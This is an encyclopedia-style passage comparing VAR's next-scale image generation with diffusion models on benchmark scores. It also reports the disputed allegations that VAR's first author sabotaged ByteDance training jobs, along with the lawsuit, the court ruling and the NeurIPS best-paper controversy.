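Other researchers improved diffusion with pretrained image-recognition networks. REPA, from October 2024, trains a diffusion transformer's internal features to match those of such a network. It lowered SiT-XL/2's FID from 2.06 to 1.42 with no increase in size. Representation autoencoders (RAE), which use a pretrained network as the encoder, followed a year later and reached an FID of 1.13 after 800 epochs. *Generation as Reverse Encoding* (2026) reports an FID of 1.09 after only 80 epochs. As with BAR, part of the advantage over VAR may come from what the pretrained networks had already learned.

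Diffusion-type models have also caught up in speed, so DiT's 250 steps no longer fairly represent the compute diffusion needs. Xu and Wang (2026), in *An End-to-End Latent-Rollout Approach*, trained a model that needs three passes through its network. VAR needs ten, though most of them process small maps.

It is also debatable whether VAR is an alternative to diffusion. *Scale-Wise VAR is Secretly Discrete Diffusion* (2025) argues that it shares the defining features of discrete diffusion, which corrupts and restores tokens instead of continuous numbers. VAR's network receives the current resolution, much as a diffusion network receives the noise level. Both networks are trained to predict the correct tokens, and both make the image clearer with every step. The paper argues that the match becomes exact if each token map depends only on the one before it. The original VAR uses all the earlier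 maps, so for that model the match is close but not exact.

*Multi-scale Autoregressive Models are Laplacian, Discrete, and Latent Diffusion Models in Disguise* (2025) likewise treats VAR and diffusion as repeated refinement, which would make VAR closely related to a kind of diffusion model. It suggests that VAR benefits from working on a compressed image, predicting tokens instead of noise, and separating coarse structure from detail. DiT also works on compressed images, so compression cannot explain VAR's lead over it, but the other two might.

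### The best ImageNet scores in 2026

The lowest FID in Xu and Wang's September 2026 comparison is 0.72, and the models that reach it were trained to minimize FID directly. FID needs statistics from tens of thousands of images, far more than a network can process in one training step. To train on it anyway, Yang and colleagues kept running averages of those statistics and computed gradients only for the current batch of 1,024 images. They used this Fréchet loss to fine-tune existing diffusion-type models to generate an image in a single pass.

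Among models in the same comparison that did not train on a Fréchet loss, GenFirst, a diffusion-type model, has the best score at 0.97. BAR, a token-based model, and *SWIFT*, which improves on RAE's successor, both score 0.99. The gap of 0.02 is smaller than the effect of evaluation choices, so BAR is level with the best diffusion-type models.

People comparing pairs of images still preferred real photographs to images from the strongest generator. When Yang and colleagues optimised one model for different recognition networks, the version with the lowest FID did not produce the best-looking pictures. On the broader measure, where real images score 1, their best 256×256 model scored 1.89.

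The same techniques can change VAR's own scores without changing its method. In *Beyond Token-Level Cross-Entropy*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the transformers of released models with a Fréchet loss. VAR-d24 improved from 2.15 to 1.51, but LlamaGen-L, with a third as many parameters, overtook it by improving from 4.41 to 1.45. VAR-d24 remained ahead on the six-network measure, at 2.65 against LlamaGen-L's 4.07.

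Fang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Fréchet Distributional Decoder Alignment for Latent Generative Models*, retrained only the tokenizer's decoder and left the transformer unchanged. One epoch lowered VAR-d24's FID from 2.11 to 1.24. The new images were also closer to real photographs when measured with two networks not used in this training, but further away when measured with a third. The 0.87 improvement in FID is more than twice VAR-d30's original lead over DiT-XL/2, yet the model generated its tokens exactly as before, so that lead is weak evidence about which way of generating images is better.

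### Text-to-image and video models

The original VAR accepted only class labels. ByteDance's Infinity, released in December 2024, extended next-scale prediction to text prompts. It predicts the individual bits of each token, which allows a codebook of 2⁶⁴ entries. During training, it flips some bits at random so the model learns to correct earlier mistakes. HART, another 2024 text-to-image model, combines next-scale prediction with a small diffusion network that restores detail lost in the tokens.

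On GenEval, which checks whether pictures contain the objects, colours and positions in a prompt, Han and colleagues list the 2-billion-parameter Infinity at 0.73. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, a diffusion model of the same size, scores 0.62, and the 20-billion-parameter Qwen-Image scores 0.87. Infinity kept VAR's speed, taking about one second to generate a 1024×1024 picture, compared with 12 seconds for the diffusion model FLUX.1-dev and 33 for Qwen-Image.

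*InfinityStar* (2025) extended the approach to video. Its 8-billion-parameter model scored 83.74 on VBench, a test of video quality and fidelity to the prompt. Two larger diffusion models, HunyuanVideo and Wan 2.1, scored 83.24 and 84.70 respectively.

In April 2026 Han and colleagues at ByteDance, including two of VAR's authors, Peng and Yuan, proposed a replacement for next-scale prediction. They argue that errors build up in VAR because the model cannot revise earlier choices. Their Generative Refinement Network (GRN) starts with a full-size grid of random tokens. At each step it predicts the whole grid, keeps a growing, randomly chosen share of the predictions and fills the other positions with random tokens again. Any part of the picture can therefore change until the end, as in diffusion.

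GRN's gains over the earlier models are modest. It scored 1.81 on ImageNet with 2 billion parameters, against VAR-d30's 1.92, and 0.76 on GenEval, against Infinity's 0.73. It took an average of four seconds per picture, four times as long as Infinity.

Han and colleagues still describe diffusion as the dominant method for generating images and video. Most of the high-scoring open models in their GenEval comparison use it, though BitDance, an autoregressive model with 14 billion parameters, scores 0.86, close to the top. The comparison omits the model size and amount of training data for two commercial systems, OpenAI's GPT Image 1 and ByteDance's own Seedream 3.0, which both score 0.84.

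## The sabotage allegations, the lawsuit and the best paper award

ByteDance dismissed Keyu Tian, VAR's first author, four months before it released Infinity. Tian had joined the company's commercial technology team as an intern in 2021, a year before finishing his undergraduate degree at Beihang University, and stayed for three years. He admits that he stopped another intern's jobs but disputes most of the other sabotage allegations.

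### From the dismissal to the lawsuit

ByteDance dismissed Tian in August 2024, and rumours about the case spread on Chinese social media in October. On 19 October, the company confirmed that an intern had maliciously interfered with the training of a research project and had been dismissed, but said that reports of more than 8,000 affected GPUs and losses of at least ten million dollars were seriously exaggerated. According to Yang Liang (杨亮, 2026), in *字节前实习生田柯宇回应“模型投毒”*, ByteDance also said that its online services and main AI models were unaffected.

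The larger figure spread anyway. Two days later, the headline of a *Fortune* article by Rogelberg (2024), *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’*, put the damage at $10 million. ByteDance later sued for about a ninth of that amount in damages.

On 5 November ByteDance sent all staff a disciplinary notice that gave only Tian's surname. The company said that in June and July 2024 he had written and altered code to attack the training of the team's research projects because he was dissatisfied with how the team allocated resources. ByteDance also informed his university and two Chinese business associations that fight fraud.

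Beijing's Haidian District People's Court accepted ByteDance's civil suit on 25 November, according to Shenma de Pengyouquan (申妈的朋友圈), in *被字节开除的实习生、北大博士田柯宇，在世界模型领域创业* (2026). The company asked for 8 million yuan (US$1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology. TechNode (2024) reported the same terms at the time. Chinese companies and their employees often sue each other, but Insurance Journal (2024) described a case against an intern, and for such a large sum, as unusual.

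ByteDance insiders told Shenma de Pengyouquan that the company at first left the matter to Tian's university. They said it sued him because he kept denying responsibility, blamed another intern and complained to the police that people were spreading false rumours about him. Tian has since denied blaming anyone else. He says ByteDance asked him who was behind certain online posts, and that he went to the police to find out, with the company's agreement.

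*田柯宇发誓，说谎会“终生研究受挫”* (2026), a Huxiu (虎嗅) article highly critical of Tian, describes a screenshot that circulated in chat groups in October 2024. In the screenshot, Tian appears to say that he had already left ByteDance when someone else altered the code and shifted the blame to him. If the screenshot is genuine, it contradicts his later denial, but Huxiu does not say whether anyone has authenticated it.

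### Three accounts of the interference

In October 2026, Bloomberg reported that Tian's new company had raised nearly $30 million from 5Y Capital, IDG Capital and other investors, at a valuation of $200 million. The company has about ten staff and no product yet. It is developing world models, which are AI systems that simulate how physical scenes change.

On 12 October the podcast *elsewhere* published a long interview in which Tian gave his version of the events of 2024. Less than 13 hours later, a statement of more than 10,000 Chinese characters appeared online with the names of five former colleagues who vouched for it. The table compares both accounts with ByteDance's notice.

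| | ByteDance | Five former colleagues | Tian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | June to July 2024 | March to July 2024 | About five times in roughly ten days |
| Motive | Dissatisfaction with the allocation of resources | Competition for computing power | To restrain an intern who was stopping other people's jobs |
| Targets | Research projects in his team | LlamaGen, then Goku | That intern's jobs only |

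The former colleagues give the longest account. They allege that Tian altered shared training software and model files and shut down running jobs, so that experiments failed or gave unreliable results. They say the first target was LlamaGen, the team's next-token model, and that the attacks moved to Goku, a video generation project, between May and July. ByteDance had started Goku in April, two months after OpenAI presented its video model Sora.

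In *田柯宇“投毒”疑云* (2026), Zimubang (字母榜) reports how the colleagues explain the change of target. Tian led the work to extend VAR to text prompts, which required many GPUs. His project and Goku initially received about the same number, but in June ByteDance began to favour Goku, which also got priority for newly rented machines. This account fits the motive in ByteDance's notice. It explains the alleged attacks on LlamaGen less well, because the colleagues say that LlamaGen used fewer than 100 GPUs and that there was not yet large-scale competition for computing power.

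They also describe much greater disruption than ByteDance acknowledged in 2024. They say Goku's training broke down every day or two at first, and later could hardly run for two or three hours at a time. During the worst month or two, staff in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle took turns watching it around the clock, and some began to doubt their own technical judgement.

According to the statement, the team discovered the cause at the end of July. On 30 July someone found altered software on one machine, and the login records showed that only Tian and the machine's owner had logged in. When the team leader asked Tian why, he said he had wanted to study the code. The next day another colleague found programs in Tian's directory that seemed designed to disrupt training, and ByteDance's security staff then questioned Tian.

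These details are specific enough for ByteDance to check against its own records, but outsiders cannot check them. The evidence for the earliest date is a March entry in ByteDance's internal code records, which the colleagues reproduce and attribute to Tian. The claim of a five-month campaign had already appeared in an anonymous open letter in December 2024, so it was not a reaction to the podcast. But the letter and the colleagues' document may have come from the same people, so the letter does not count as independent confirmation.

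The five were well placed to know what happened. They include LlamaGen's first author and two of Goku's joint first authors. ifeng Tech (凤凰网科技) counted three named witnesses in *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026) and found from their public profiles that all three had been interns at ByteDance. The five are not neutral, because several of them worked on the projects they say Tian attacked.

Tian says the trouble began when a new intern joined the team in 2024. He says the intern took up computing resources meant for others and then began stopping their programs, mostly those of quieter colleagues. According to Tian, people complained to the team leader, but nothing changed. One evening, a colleague told him there was no point in submitting jobs because the intern would shut them down. Neither Zimubang nor ifeng Tech quotes anyone else confirming this description of the intern.

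Tian then had ChatGPT write a program that could stall or stop the intern's jobs, so that others could use the GPUs they occupied. He says he ran it by hand each time. He accepts that he harmed the intern's experiments, but insists he never touched anyone else's and never lacked GPUs himself. He called his motive a simple sense of justice, though he described his behaviour as immature and impulsive and conceded that the other intern had acted more openly. He says he explained what he had done at an internal meeting in late July 2024 and apologised to everyone present.

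In all three accounts, Tian deliberately interfered with a colleague's work. The main factual dispute is whether he altered software that the whole team used. If he did, he could not have harmed only one person's experiments, and his account is wrong about more than the dates. ByteDance's notice partly supports the former colleagues' account because it mentions altered code and research projects, but it doesn't identify any project and covers two months instead of five.

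### The ruling and the appeal

The Haidian court ordered Tian to pay ByteDance 500,000 yuan (about US$75,000) for breach of contract. It rejected the company's demands for a public apology and 8 million yuan in tort damages (compensation for harm caused by a wrongful act).

That does not mean the judges believed his version. A court can reject a tort claim because the plaintiff has not proved the amount of the loss, or for legal reasons unrelated to who did what. Zimubang reported that the court had not published its judgment by 16 October 2026, and found no sign that any court had ruled on the former colleagues' specific allegations.

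ifeng Tech, Huxiu and Zimubang all describe the ruling without giving its date. Yang's article places it shortly before the best paper award of December 2024, but that would have left the court only about a week to decide a case it had accepted on 25 November. A later date is much more likely.

Reports also differ on whether Tian must give up his wages on top of the 500,000 yuan. Bloomberg is the best source because its reporters saw a copy of the ruling. ifeng Tech's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026) and Zhidongxi's (智东西) *前字节实习生创办世界模型公司，估值已达2亿美元* (2026) relay its report in Chinese. Both say he must pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract and also forfeit everything he earned.

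In the podcast, Tian explained the sum differently. He said that the 500,000 yuan was exactly his three years of intern wages plus some of ByteDance's legal costs, and that the court had dismissed all the other claims. If so, the 500,000 yuan includes the wages, and "forfeiting" them may just describe how the court arrived at the figure. His explanation is plausible because the claims the press reported in 2024 did not include repayment of wages. But those reports did not mention a contract claim either, so they were probably incomplete. Bloomberg's account has better support, but only the text of the judgment can settle the matter.

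Tian says that he considers the award fair and accepts it. ByteDance appealed, and the appeal was still pending in mid-October 2026.

### The best paper award

News of the NeurIPS award broke on 4 December 2024, nine days after the court had accepted the suit. The South China Morning Post noted that VAR was one of more than 50 ByteDance papers at that year's conference. It also reported speculation that the first author was the intern the company was suing.

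NeurIPS said that its award committees had considered all accepted papers equally and judged them on scientific merit, without separate regard to authorship. This follows from the conference's blind review, in which reviewers do not know who wrote the papers. According to Huxiu, NeurIPS gave the same answer when asked about Tian. The conference gave best paper and runner-up awards to five papers that year and called them "ground-breaking".

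That answer did not satisfy the anonymous critics who published *Ethical Challenges Related to the NeurIPS 2024 Best Paper Award* the same month. They accepted that the paper was "technically sound" and did not challenge any of its results. They objected that honouring it would lead researchers to think that success matters more than integrity, and pointed out that the NeurIPS mission statement includes a commitment to "the highest ethical standards". They asked the research community to reconsider the award, and ByteDance to retract the paper and work with the organisers to withdraw the prize.

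They also argued that the misconduct had helped to produce the paper. They alleged that Tian had gained access to company GPUs by hacking, used them for VAR, and sabotaged other projects to keep all the available resources for himself. This is the more serious charge against the paper, but the letter contains no figures for the computing power involved and no dates for its use. Tian said in the podcast that the claim that he had produced the paper with seized resources was pure rumour.

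The timing makes the charge hard to sustain for the results in the original preprint, which Tian and colleagues published at the beginning of April 2024. ByteDance dates the interference to June and July, after those models had been built. Even the former colleagues say it began only in March, a few weeks before the preprint, and the competition with Goku for GPUs came later and concerned the text-to-image version. Tian could have misused GPUs before the alleged sabotage, or while preparing the conference version, but the letter gives no evidence of either.

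There is also some disagreement about who deserves credit for the work. Huxiu quotes the personal website of Yi Jiang, the paper's second author: "I led the development of VAR from initial concept to implementation." The award went to the paper and its five authors, so withdrawing it would also have penalised four people whom neither ByteDance nor the open letter accused of sabotage.

### The text-to-image demonstration

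The 2026 statement contains an allegation that was not in the open letter. In 2024, Tian ran an internal demonstration of what he presented as the text-to-image version of VAR, and colleagues tried it every day. The five former colleagues say the demonstration was actually running PixArt, an openly available text-to-image model from another team.

They say they discovered this in August 2024, when the team reviewed Tian's work after his dismissal. According to the statement, the demonstration silently added the word "City" to every prompt, so that its pictures would not match PixArt's if someone gave both the same prompt. Testers had already wondered why buildings kept appearing in the background. The former colleagues also say the model Tian was actually training had serious problems and fell far short of what he had shown. The team had to redo much of the work, which led to Infinity.

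If this is true, Tian misled his own team about a project that used more than a thousand GPUs. Other testers could confirm or deny the odd buildings, but so far the statement is the only evidence for the allegation. Tian did not address it in the podcast, but that interview came out before the statement. Neither he nor ByteDance had responded to the new claims when ifeng Tech published its article on 13 October.

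According to Zimubang, the statement also concludes that the prizewinning paper contains serious fabrication. The PixArt allegation does not support that conclusion, because it concerns an unpublished system that took text prompts, while the paper reports on models that generate ImageNet pictures from class labels. Anyone can download and test those models, and when Yang and colleagues measured the largest one's FID, it was close to the published score.
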